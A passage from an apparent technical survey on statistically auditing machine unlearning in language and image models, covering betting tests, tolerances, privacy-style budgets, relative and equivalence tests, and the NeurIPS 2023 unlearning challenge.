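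They then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a group of unrelated tasks, and tried a range of tolerances. The smallest, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself with a different temperature, top-p and maximum length. The largest, 0.076, was the distance to a version trained to refuse less. At the low end, the test flagged all five models every time. Detection fell as the tolerance approached each model's own distance. The model trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

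For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3's results with and without worked examples in the prompt. For the 8B model this was 0.0072, and the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly every run after 100 samples. Worked examples helped the 70B model far more, so its tolerance was 0.0604. Aya-23-35B's average score was about 50% higher than the 70B model's, but that difference was within the tolerance, and the test found no difference in 10 runs of up to 600 samples.

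The tolerance is also hard to estimate. Richter and colleagues approximate the distance with a trained network, which tends to underestimate the largest possible gap. For two heavily altered checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as they added data, until they had used the whole dataset. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore means little without knowing which network and how much data were used to estimate it.

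### What a tolerance does to rare leaks

Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the wealth on every pair, including ties, and this can prevent the test from detecting differences in rare behavior. Suppose the edited model leaks in 9% of answers, the never-trained model leaks in 2%, and the tester tolerates an excess of five percentage points. If φ can use its full range, ε is 0.05, so the division reduces the wealth by about 5% per pair. Even the best bet increases the wealth by only about 2.5% per pair before this division. The wealth therefore shrinks, and the test will almost never reject, although the true excess of seven points is above the tolerance. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects a difference assumes that the learned bets increase the wealth faster than the division reduces it.

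González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, avoid the problem by subtracting the tolerance inside the bet. For a yes-or-no score, the factor becomes

1 + λ(*b* − *b*′ − 0.05),

where λ is the stake. A smaller stake now also means a smaller charge. With a stake of 0.2, a tie costs 1%, and the wealth in this example reaches 20 after about 1,500 pairs on average. Their full method learns both the stake and an MMD witness function from earlier observations.

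González and colleagues used this test to check differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a program's output distribution. At the strictest setting, the test detected two faulty programs after about 190 and 1,140 observations on average, though it missed the second in 15% of runs. An earlier fixed-sample test had missed both with 500,000 observations. Part of the improvement comes from the new test's tighter formula for converting the privacy limit into an MMD, rather than from early stopping.

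### Testing an edited model against a never-trained one

Richter and colleagues compared changed models with their originals, but the procedure also works with a never-trained model as the reference. In that case, the behavior function should detect the forgotten fact. The tester draws each question at random from the forget set, with replacement, and collects a new answer from each model.

To test for residual behavior, the bet should increase the wealth only when the edited model leaks more than the never-trained one. A freely learned φ can increase the wealth from any difference in scores, so the test would also reject a model that leaks less.

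Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not meant for isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a special phrase triggers. A similar problem arises when a model retains knowledge of only one of the 20 authors it was meant to forget. To detect this sooner, a tester can split the initial wealth equally among 20 bettors, one per author, and add up their wealth. This is valid because, as Ramdas and colleagues note, the average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they depend on one another. If one author's leak rate is 21% and every other rate is 1%, the split test needs about 1,100 pairs on average with the best stake, compared with about 1,800 for a single bettor.

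A long test also depends on the judge staying the same. If the same judge scores both answers at the same time, a change in the judge affects both models, and a bet on exact equality stays fair. If the never-trained model's scores come from an old log, a stricter or more lenient judge can look like a change in the edited model. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers, whose scores can change only if the judge does. This detected a switch to a different version of the judge in all 60 runs.

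### If the test never rejects

When the null hypothesis is true, the test has at least a 95% chance of never rejecting, so the tester needs to set a maximum number of pairs. As with any test, reaching that maximum without rejecting does not establish equality. In this test, a real difference may go undetected because the bets were poor. The tester should report the number of pairs used and the highest wealth reached.

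A betting test can support similarity only if the bettor bets on it. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, do this for prompts that an edit should not affect. Their null hypothesis is that the edited model's decisions differ from the original's on at least 2% of such prompts. A bettor who stakes everything on no change multiplies the wealth by 1/0.98 with each unchanged decision and reaches 20 after 149 prompts, but a single changed decision reduces the wealth to zero. Usama and Qadir spread the money over several possible rates of change, which raises the minimum to 172 prompts but means the test can still succeed after a few changes. In simulations, the test wrongly certified 3.3% of updates whose true rate was exactly 2%, compared with 33% for an ordinary confidence bound recomputed every five prompts.

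Few edits would qualify for this certificate. When Usama and Qadir trained two models on 400 false facts, the training changed 81% to 98% of the models' decisions on other prompts.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, run four bets on the same data to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by no more than a set tolerance. The threshold for each bet is 2/α (40 at α = 0.05), which limits the chance of any wrong decision to 5%. If the score records leaks instead of correct answers, the same design can decide whether an edited model leaks more than, less than or about as much as the never-trained model.

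Such tests can also save human labor. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) asks people to label only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree, because identical outputs get the same score whatever the correct label is. In the audits that needed labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labeling inputs uniformly.

### When a fixed sample size is better

A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about 130 answers per model for 80% power when the leak rates are 9% and 2%. The betting test with a stake of 0.4 needs roughly 200 pairs for the same power, but it stops after about 150 on average. If the edited model leaks 30% of the time, the betting test stops after about 34 pairs, while the fixed test still uses all 130.

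*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) describes earlier betting strategies as guarding against data chosen by an adversary, and gets more power from bets designed for independent data. But when answers cost a fraction of a cent and arrive all at once, stopping early saves almost nothing, and a fixed sample with an exact test is simpler and more powerful. Betting is worthwhile when each answer requires long reasoning or human review, when the difference could be much larger than the smallest one that matters, or when monitoring has no planned end.

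## When exact equality is the wrong hypothesis

Two models with different training histories almost never have identical output distributions, so with enough answers a good test will reject equality even if the difference is harmless. Suppose an edited model leaks in 2.1% of its answers and a never-trained model in 2.0%, a gap that a different random seed might cause. With about 315,000 answers from each model, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has over 11,000 paired trials, so an effect could be statistically significant but far too small to matter. A more useful hypothesis allows for some difference. The tester then has to decide how much to allow, and whether the auditor must prove that the difference is too large or the developer must prove that it is small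 enough.

### The formal definition of unlearning

The formal definition that many papers on unlearning use already allows a small difference. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, adapted it from differential privacy. It compares two ways of producing a model:

1. Train on all the data, then run the unlearning algorithm on the forget set.
2. Train on the data without the forget set, then run the same unlearning algorithm with an empty list of deletions.

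Training and unlearning usually involve chance, for example in the order of the data or in deliberately added noise. Each procedure therefore has a distribution over possible models. Call these distributions *P* and *Q*. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *W* of possible models,

*P*(*W*) ≤ e^ε *Q*(*W*) + δ and *Q*(*W*) ≤ e^ε *P*(*W*) + δ.

This must hold for every dataset and for every forget set no larger than an agreed size. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical. An ε of 0.1 allows any probability to differ by up to a factor of about 1.105, and δ adds a fixed allowance. The same limits apply to anything computed from the models, including their answers, as long as the answer probabilities are averaged over training runs.

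The hockey-stick divergence measures how far two distributions exceed such a budget. For a list of possible outcomes *i* and a factor γ = e^ε, it is

HS_γ(*P*‖*Q*) = sum over *i* of max(*P*(*i*) − γ*Q*(*i*), 0).

The name comes from the graph of max(*t* − γ, 0), which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. A method meets the definition exactly when the divergence is at most δ in both directions. The table shows this calculation for made-up answers to one question, with ε = 0.1.

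| Answer | Edited model | Never-trained model | Amount over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten fact | 5% | 2% | 0.05 − 1.105 × 0.02 = 0.028 |
| Wrong guess | 57% | 58% | 0 |
| Refusal | 38% | 40% | 0 |

The divergence is 0.028 in this direction and zero in the other. At ε = 1, the allowed factor is 2.72 and the divergence is zero in both directions, although the edited model still leaks the fact two and a half times as often as the never-trained model. Sekhari and colleagues assume an ε of at most 1 for simplicity, so a budget within their range can allow this much residual behavior. If the never-trained model never gives the fact, no ε allows a leak, but a δ of 0.01 would allow one in every hundred answers. A developer who reports only "ε = 1" therefore tells an affected person very little about how often the model leaks the fact.

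Researchers disagree about what reference an unlearned model should be compared with. A 2019 definition uses a model that was simply retrained. Sekhari and colleagues contrast this with their own definition, which can cancel out side effects of the unlearning procedure, much like the control described earlier, in which the tester also runs the procedure on the never-trained model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that some suitable reference algorithm exists. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the definition of Sekhari and colleagues can be stricter than necessary even in toy cases, because it guards against the most knowledgeable attacker possible.

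*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) raises a more basic problem. As formally defined, unlearning removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. If a model could work out a dangerous recipe from the remaining data, a perfectly unlearned model should still be able to work it out. A developer who wants the recipe gone needs an absolute limit on how often the model gives it, and comparison with a model never trained on the forget set does not provide one.

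### Testing a claimed budget

An auditor can try to disprove a claimed ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) does this by guessing which data a model has forgotten. Its tests of uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 set aside 4,500 training images as candidates. Each run trains a model on the remaining images and a random half of the candidates, then unlearns that half. The auditor uses the resulting model to guess, for 3,000 of the candidates, whether each was in the forgotten half. After perfect unlearning, about 1,500 guesses would be right. A higher score over repeated runs gives a 95% confidence lower bound on ε.

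Training further on the retained images gave a lower bound of 81.5, and a method based on second derivatives of the loss gave 142.5. The proof of the second method's guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Two methods whose guarantees apply to neural networks gave lower bounds close to zero.

An ε of 81.5 corresponds to a factor above 10³⁵, but this is less alarming than it looks because it covers the deletion of 2,250 images at once. Divided evenly, ε would be about 0.04 per image, so the auditor may know very little about any particular one. The model's accuracy is a more concrete sign of residual behavior. It was 59% on the forgotten images after further training, compared with 53% on images the model had never seen.

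A lower bound near zero may reflect a weak audit. Sarmasarkar and colleagues checked this on two simpler procedures with a certified ε of 100. Their best lower bounds were about 2.3 for one and 11 for the other. Overly cautious certificates may explain some of that gap, but a low bound does not confirm that a method has kept to its budget.

### An experiment with ten forgotten images

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* shows how a test of the formal definition can fail models that are safe by construction. The researchers trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a similar photograph collection with ten categories, and then had it forget ten randomly chosen images. They used simplified versions of four unlearning methods:

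- Finetuning continues training on the retained images.
- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forgotten images.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) pulls weights back toward their values before training if they matter for the forgotten images but not for the retained ones.
- The random-label method trains on the forgotten images with random labels, then finetunes on the retained images.

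For comparison, they also retrained two groups of networks from scratch without the ten images, changing one setting in each group. One group trained for five passes through the data instead of ten, and the other used batches of 256 images instead of 128. None of these networks can have retained information from the ten images, because none were trained on them.

Each observation in these tests is one trained network, because the definition concerns the randomness of training. The researchers produced 5,000 networks of each kind and divided them into ten groups of 500 to repeat each test ten times. The table gives the share of repetitions in which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* reports a rejection. The last column is for the relative test explained below.

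| Network | Equality (MMD) | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| SSD | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The MMD test rejected equality every time, even for the properly retrained networks. DrMMD, a variant of MMD that is more sensitive to rare features, gave the same results. KALE, the related statistic that did well on narrow bumps, rejected equality at most half the time, which the researchers attribute partly to the number of dimensions. KALE's lower rejection rate therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

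A tolerance of ε = 0.1 did not solve the problem. The hockey-stick test always rejected the network retrained for half the passes but almost never rejected pruning or SSD. It measures how much two distributions differ, whatever the cause, and halving the training apparently changes a network more than pruning a few neurons does. If ε were raised until the retrained network passed, pruning and SSD would probably pass as well.

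The researchers suggest a better null hypothesis: the unlearned network matches some network retrained without the forgotten images using any reasonable training procedure. They describe a practical test of this hypothesis as an open problem and propose a relative test instead.

### Which model is nearer?

The relative test uses samples from the original, unlearned and never-trained models. Its null hypothesis is that the unlearned model is at least as close to the never-trained model as to the original:

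MMD(unlearned, never-trained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original).

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) developed the method in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* to determine which of two image generators produced pictures closer to a set of real ones. In the unlearning version, the unlearned model takes the place of the real pictures, and a rejection is evidence that it is still nearer to the original model.

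The tester estimates both squared MMDs, subtracts the second from the first and divides by the standard error of the difference. A large positive result leads to rejection. Both estimates use the same sample from the unlearned model, so they tend to rise and fall together, and the standard error has to take this into account:

variance of the difference = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance.

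Suppose the estimates are 0.030 and 0.020, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.003 and a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 0.0036, and the p-value is about 0.003. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 0.005 and a p-value of 0.023. Bounliphone and colleagues found that reusing the shared sample in this way gave more power than splitting it to keep the estimates independent.

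The null hypothesis allows all three models to differ, so their answers are not exchangeable and shuffling labels would not give a valid threshold. The test instead uses a normal approximation for large samples, which requires the unlearned model to differ from both of the others. Unlike a permutation test, it is therefore not guaranteed to be valid at every sample size.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the relative test never rejected the retrained networks or the random-label method, and always rejected finetuning, pruning and SSD. Ribero concludes that those three were ineffective at forgetting, but cautions that more rigorous versions would be needed to rank the methods in practice. Zero rejections in ten repetitions are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 26%.

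### How a model can pass the relative test and still leak

An unlearned model can be closer to the never-trained model than to the original and still keep much of the targeted behavior. Suppose the original model reveals a secret in 80% of its answers, the unlearned model in 30% and the never-trained model in 2%. With a kernel that compares only whether answers leak the secret, the MMD between two models is the difference between their leak rates. The unlearned model is 28 points from the never-trained model and 50 from the original, so it passes a test of relative closeness, even though it leaks the secret 15 times as often as the never-trained model. With this kernel, any leak rate below the midpoint of 41% passes.

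This also happens with real methods. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU results, the single-answer leak rate after NPO was closer to the never-trained model's than to the original's, so the unlearned model would pass despite its residual behavior.

A damaged model can pass for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Suppose unlearning leaves a model that answers every question with the same gibberish, which the original and never-trained models never produce. With an exact-match kernel, its squared MMD from either model is 1 plus the chance that two of that model's answers match. If the original model gives a memorized answer 80% of the time and its other answers never repeat, this chance is 0.64. If the never-trained model gives one guess 20% of the time and its other answers never repeat, the chance is 0.04. The damaged model is therefore nearer to the never-trained model (1.04 against 1.64) only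 because the never-trained model's answers are more varied.

The opposite error is also possible. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the comparison networks were retrained without ten of the training images, so they should be close to the original networks on most measurements. If an unlearning method moves a network far from both, a side effect such as extra training may decide which one is slightly nearer. The test compares only which distance is smaller, and with a large sample even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Finetuning adds training that the retrained networks did not get, so its failure may not be entirely due to memory of the ten images. Finetuning the retrained networks too would be a useful check, and it is closer to the comparison that Sekhari and colleagues define.

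A weak relative test also favors the developer, because its null hypothesis is that unlearning worked. Suppose the unlearned model leaks in 50% of answers and the other two rates are still 80% and 2%. The unlearned model is closer to the original, so it should fail. But a test based on leak counts would detect this only about 18% of the time with 20 answers from each model, compared with about 95% of the time with 400 answers from each.

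The tester can reverse the hypotheses so that a developer has to show that the unlearned model is nearer to the never-trained one. Running the test in both directions can also give an inconclusive result, where there is not enough evidence to tell which is nearer. *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) counts these results separately when it compares image generators. An audit should do the same and also report both distances, which would immediately expose the gibberish model.

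### Why unlearning may be unable to match retraining

Some unlearning methods cannot in general reproduce a retrained model, even approximately. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove this for methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, without information about the order in which the model learned its data. Gradient ascent and NPO are such methods when used without retained data.

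The proof is about linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty for moving far from the previous stage's weights, so they end up with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set.

A version with one weight θ and one forgotten example (*x*, *y*) shows what happens next. The squared error is (*x*θ − *y*)², and each step of gradient ascent with step size η changes θ to

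θ + 2η*x*(*x*θ − *y*).

If two models' weights differ by Δ, subtracting one update from the other cancels the term with *y* and leaves a new difference of (1 + 2η*x*²)Δ. With η = 0.05 and *x* = 1, the difference grows by 10% at every step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. In the full theorem, the part of the difference that lies in directions covered by the forget set grows in the same way. The models' predictions on new data therefore diverge exponentially, and after enough steps at most one model can be close to a given retrained model.

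Giving each model its own target, retrained in that model's order, would solve the problem only for short runs. The two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so eventually at least one model must be far from its target.

Gradient ascent also ruins language models if it runs for long, so Yu and colleagues checked whether the order of training matters within a few steps of unlearning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, on instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, then unlearned the refusals. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 if last. Models forgot the most recently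 learned material most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training.

These experiments show that the result depends on training history, which a method that ignores history cannot correct for. They did not include a retrained model, so they do not show how far each model was from the ideal. The theorem also does not cover methods that use retained data (such as finetuning on it), prepare for unlearning during training, or come with certificates based on stronger access. Ribero states the result too broadly in writing that a model will always keep a "permanent footprint" of deleted data unless it retraces its original training. A mismatch with a retrained model does not mean that the secret has survived, since the two models may differ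 in their mathematics scores instead.

Whether exact unlearning requires the retained data depends on the model. Suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, currently 5, and someone wants to delete a 14. The total was 50, so the average of the other nine is 36/9 = 4. This is exact unlearning using only the model, the deleted number and the count, and Sekhari and colleagues use the same formula to illustrate it. Now suppose the model is the largest number in the dataset. The datasets {3, 9} and {8, 9} both give 9, but after deleting the 9, the first should give 3 and the second 8. The model and the forget set are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the correct result.

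Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove a general result of this second kind in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. If two datasets produce the same model but need very different models after the same deletion, no method that sees only the model and the forget set can come close to retraining in both cases and remain useful. They also prove that a model has to memorize more about its data to support many different deletions. When a method sees only the model and the forget set, a test of exact equality is almost certain to reject, so an auditor learns little by running it.

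### Making the developer prove that the difference is small

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a stated tolerance, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. Drug regulators face the same problem with generic drugs, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) traces early uses of the method to that field. Under this test, a small sample counts against the developer, because it rarely provides enough evidence to rule out a difference that large.

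For residual behavior, the quantity of interest is the excess leak rate, the edited model's rate minus the never-trained model's. With *n* answers from each model and observed rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an approximate upper 95% bound on the true excess is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ + 1.645 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}.

If this bound is below the tolerance, the test rejects the assumption of a large excess. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points.

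| Leaks, edited model | Leaks, never-trained model | Observed excess | Upper bound | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | Yes |
| 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0 points | 2.3 points | No |

The second developer has the better observed result but fails, because 100 answers are too few to rule out an excess of 2 points. An ordinary test of equality would find no significant difference in either case.

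The normal approximation is rough when there are only one to three leaks. A score-based interval, which suits small counts better, gives upper bounds of about 1.9 and 3.4 points. The verdicts stay the same, but the first bound is only just below the 2-point tolerance. The normal approximation can also pass models too often. If the edited model truly leaks in 2% of answers and the never-trained model never leaks, the excess equals the tolerance, so the test should pass the edited model at most 5% of the time. With 300 answers from each model, the formula above passes it about 15% of the time. When leaks are this few, an auditor should use an exact or score-based method, or collect more answers.

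Tighter tolerances require more answers. If both models have a true leak rate of 1%, certifying the edited model with 80% probability requires about 310 answers from each model at a tolerance of 2 percentage points, 1,200 at 1 point and 122,000 at 0.1 points.

The upper bound limits only excess leaks, so a model that refuses every question would pass. If the goal is indistinguishability, the tester needs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large excess and one to rule out a large shortfall. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to check whether shrinking a model has changed its accuracy by less than a margin set in advance. With each test at the 5% level, the models pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. The tests need no correction for multiple testing because both must reject.

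Liu and Gandy extend equivalence tests to whole distributions, with the null hypothesis that the MMD is at least some margin θ. Shuffling labels would again give the wrong threshold, because it simulates equal distributions, while the null hypothesis is that they differ. Their first version uses a normal approximation, which certifies too many models as equivalent when θ is small, because the estimated MMD is far from normally distributed when the two sources are nearly equal.

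The second version of the test uses the fact that the true MMD is at most the estimated MMD plus the distances between each sample and its source. The tester estimates those two distances by resampling the answers with replacement and takes a high percentile of their sum. If θ is 0.10, the estimated MMD is 0.04 and that percentile is 0.05, the true MMD is probably no more than 0.09, which is below θ, so the test certifies equivalence. This version controls false certificates better than the first but has less power.

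A margin in MMD units is hard to interpret. In the earlier example of a name leaked in 5% of answers, the leak by itself produces an MMD of only 0.05, so a model with that leak could still be certified at θ = 0.10. A general kernel is reasonable for certifying similarity on unrelated prompts, but the tolerance for a known secret should be a leak rate.

The hockey-stick test and the betting test for behavioral shift also have a tolerance, but their null hypothesis is that the difference between the models is within that tolerance, so neither test can certify that the models are similar.

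### Who should set the tolerance

The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten do with 0.03. The researchers also checked the test with a design that was meant to fail. It did worse than the best of the others by 0.025 to 0.041 (90% interval), so it would also have counted as equivalent under their widest margin, 0.05.

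A developer who picks the tolerance after seeing the results can nearly always pass. Fixing it in advance prevents this but does not stop the developer from choosing a generous one. The choice depends on how much harm a leak does and how often people can try to extract the information, which are not statistical questions. An excess of 2 percentage points might be acceptable for an outdated sports result but not for a private person's phone number, because someone who asks repeatedly would soon get the number.

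For private data, the people whose data it is, or a regulator acting for them, should set the limit, because a leak would harm those people. The law is little help in choosing the number. Sekhari and colleagues noted in 2021 that data-deletion laws such as the European Union's GDPR did not make clear whether deletion extends to trained models at all. For side effects on unrelated prompts, the developer and its customers are better placed to decide, because they can weigh a small loss of quality against the cost of retraining.

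The statistician's job is to calculate the sample size and to warn when a tolerance is unrealistic. If the tolerance is smaller than the usual variation between properly retrained models, some of those models will fail the test. Liu and Gandy also offer a way to compute the margin from the data, as the smallest difference the test could detect with a chosen power. This margin reflects what the sample can support, but it is a poor basis for deciding what is safe, because a smaller sample would presumably justify a wider margin.

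*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data support rather than fixing one. In the leak example, the developers would report 1.6 and 2.3 points (or, better, 1.9 and 3.4), and readers could compare those figures with their own limits. This is a good default for published audits, but a decision to release a model still needs a limit set beforehand.

### Matching the hypothesis to the question

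| Question | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the edit change the model's answers? | The edited and original models have the same distribution | The edit had some effect |
| Does the edited model still leak too much? | It leaks no more often than the never-trained model | Residual behavior remains |
| Is any remaining excess acceptably small? | The excess is at least the tolerance | The behavior is gone, within the tolerance |
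| Can the edited model stand in for a never-trained one? | They differ by at least the tolerance, in either direction | The models are similar on the measured behavior |
| Is a claimed privacy budget false? | The unlearning method keeps to the claimed ε and δ | The claim is false |
| Is the edited model still mostly like the original? | It is at least as close to the never-trained model | It is nearer to the original |
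| Is a dangerous answer rare enough, whatever its source? | Its rate is at or above a fixed ceiling | The rate is below the ceiling on these prompts |

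## Many never-trained models, one, or none

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Thousands of answers from one edited and one never-trained model can therefore show that those two models differ, but not that the unlearning method caused the difference. A claim about the method requires several training runs of each kind. For a large language model, even one never-trained model may cost too much, and an auditor without one has to rely on stronger assumptions.

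### Ordinary variation between training runs

Suppose an edited model leaks in 4% of 10,000 answers and a never-trained model in 2%. The p-value for the difference is far below one in a million. But if the leak rates of never-trained models vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, two such models would differ by two points or more about 16% of the time, so the gap may be unrelated to the forgotten material. More answers would not help, because they would only measure the same two models more precisely. Forget quality on TOFU has the same limitation, since it uses a single never-trained model for each forget set.

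The order of the data alone can greatly affect a test's result. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained 100 image classifiers that learned and then unlearned the same picture, changing only the order of the data. They then ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data. On average, the attack gave a probability above 90% that the picture had been in the training data, but for ten of the 100 models it wrongly classified the picture as unseen. An auditor who tested only one of those ten would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

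Never-trained models with different seeds provide a baseline. Suppose the auditor trains 19 of them, and the edited model leaks more than all 19. If the edited model were a twentieth draw from the same distribution, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05. With three seeds, the number Cho and colleagues used for FADE, the p-value cannot be below 0.25. The auditor can also rank the models on whole answers, using each model's average MMD to all the others.

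That result concerns one edited model. To test the unlearning method, the auditor trains several original models, applies the method to each, and shuffles the "edited" and "never-trained" labels among whole models. Three edited and three never-trained models allow 20 relabellings, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 if every edited model leaks more than every never-trained one. With five of each, the p-value can be as low as 1/252, or about 0.004.

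### The NeurIPS challenge

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, which drew 1,121 teams. In the competition's scenario, a classifier estimates a person's age group from a photograph, and some people ask for the deletion of their photographs, which make up about 2% of the training set. The organizers trained 512 models without those photographs, ran each submitted unlearning program 512 times, and scored the program in four steps.

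1. Show a forgotten photograph to all 1,024 models. Record each model's probability *p* for the correct age group as log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], a scale on which the values are closer to a normal distribution.
2. Try many simple rules for telling the unlearned models from the never-trained ones by this number. Some rules use one cut-off. Others use two, which can detect a distribution that has the right center but is too narrow.
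3. For each rule, find the share *a* of unlearned models and the share *b* of never-trained models that it misclassifies. Convert these into an estimate of the privacy budget, ε = the larger of log[(1 − δ − *a*)/*b*] and log[(1 − δ − *b*)/*a*], and keep the highest estimate from any rule.
4. Award points for each photograph, halving them with every additional 0.5 of ε. Average the points, then reduce the result if the unlearned models are less accurate than the never-trained ones on retained or new photographs.

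If a rule misclassifies 20% of the unlearned models and 10% of the never-trained ones, and δ is negligible, the two estimates are log 8 and log 4.5, and ε is the larger, about 2.1. The organizers scored each photograph separately because two methods with the same overall ε can differ greatly on individual photographs.

The estimates of ε tend to be too high because the organizers chose the best rule on the same models they used to measure it. If five unlearned models and one never-trained model lie above a cut-off, the formula gives log 5, or 1.6, but chance alone splits six models at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Triantafillou and colleagues found that this overfitting did not change the ranking of the methods. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for stating how much privacy a method provides.

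To save time, the organizers started all 512 unlearned copies from one original model, so the competition scores did not reflect variation between original models. They later re-evaluated seven of the top methods with a separate original model for each unlearned copy. The ranking was mostly stable, but the competition had underrated Fanchuan, which adds no random noise and so probably produces similar copies when they all start from the same model.

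Several entries outperformed established methods. But the teams, unlike the developers of the older methods, had spent weeks improving their scores on this measure, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Further training on the retained photographs alone did worst, producing models that classified 93.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly, compared with 85.6% for never-trained models. Such accuracy gaps were a poor substitute for the full evaluation, though, since several methods with similar gaps had very different scores.

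The most rigorous version of the evaluation trains 1,024 original models and 1,024 never-trained models, then repeats this with new models for a total of 20 repetitions, or about 41,000 training runs. Reusing the same models in every repetition gave a similar ranking with 2,048 runs. Even that takes far more computation than retraining once, so the evaluation is worthwhile only if its results carry over to later deletion requests.

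### Judging a single unlearned model

The competition scored unlearning methods, but an auditor often has to judge a single unlearned model. Hayes and colleagues adapted a likelihood-ratio test from privacy research for this purpose. Their test, U-LiRA, evaluates one example at a time.

1. Train a model on a dataset that includes the example, then unlearn the example. Train another model on the same dataset without it.
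2. Repeat this with many datasets, and record each model's log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] for the correct label.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the never-trained models.
4. Compute the same value for the model under audit. Divide the height of the first curve at that point by the sum of both heights. A result above ½ means that the model more closely resembles one that learned and unlearned the example.

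Suppose the unlearned models average 3, the never-trained models average 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. An audited model with a value of 2.5 then gives a result of 0.73. Separate curves for each example matter because almost any model classifies an easy picture confidently, whether or not it was trained on that picture. An attack that applies one rule to all pictures gives wrong results for such cases.

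Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then had each classifier forget 40 different sets of 200 pictures, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a standard attack that used one rule for all pictures were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times that of the standard attack. The standard attack was right less than 55% of the time, so by that measure the unlearning looked close to successful.

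Unlearning also made some pictures easier to identify as training data. NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while training on the retained data, did this to nearly 70% of the retained pictures. People who never asked for deletion could therefore lose privacy when other people's data is deleted.

### The cost for language models

In a language-model experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses 20 times, each time in a different order. They repeated this with 300 invented examples added, a mix of random strings, private details and false statements. They then unlearned one type of example at a time. For private details and false statements, U-LiRA stayed at least 80% accurate throughout. For random strings, its accuracy fell until the second pass of one unlearning method and then rose, because the models had started to assign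 the strings abnormally low probabilities.

Part of this accuracy may come from U-LiRA detecting effects of the 200 invented examples that were not unlearned. The unlearned models had been trained on all 300 examples and had unlearned only 100, while the never-trained models had been trained on none of them. The never-trained models would have been a cleaner reference if their training data had included those 200.

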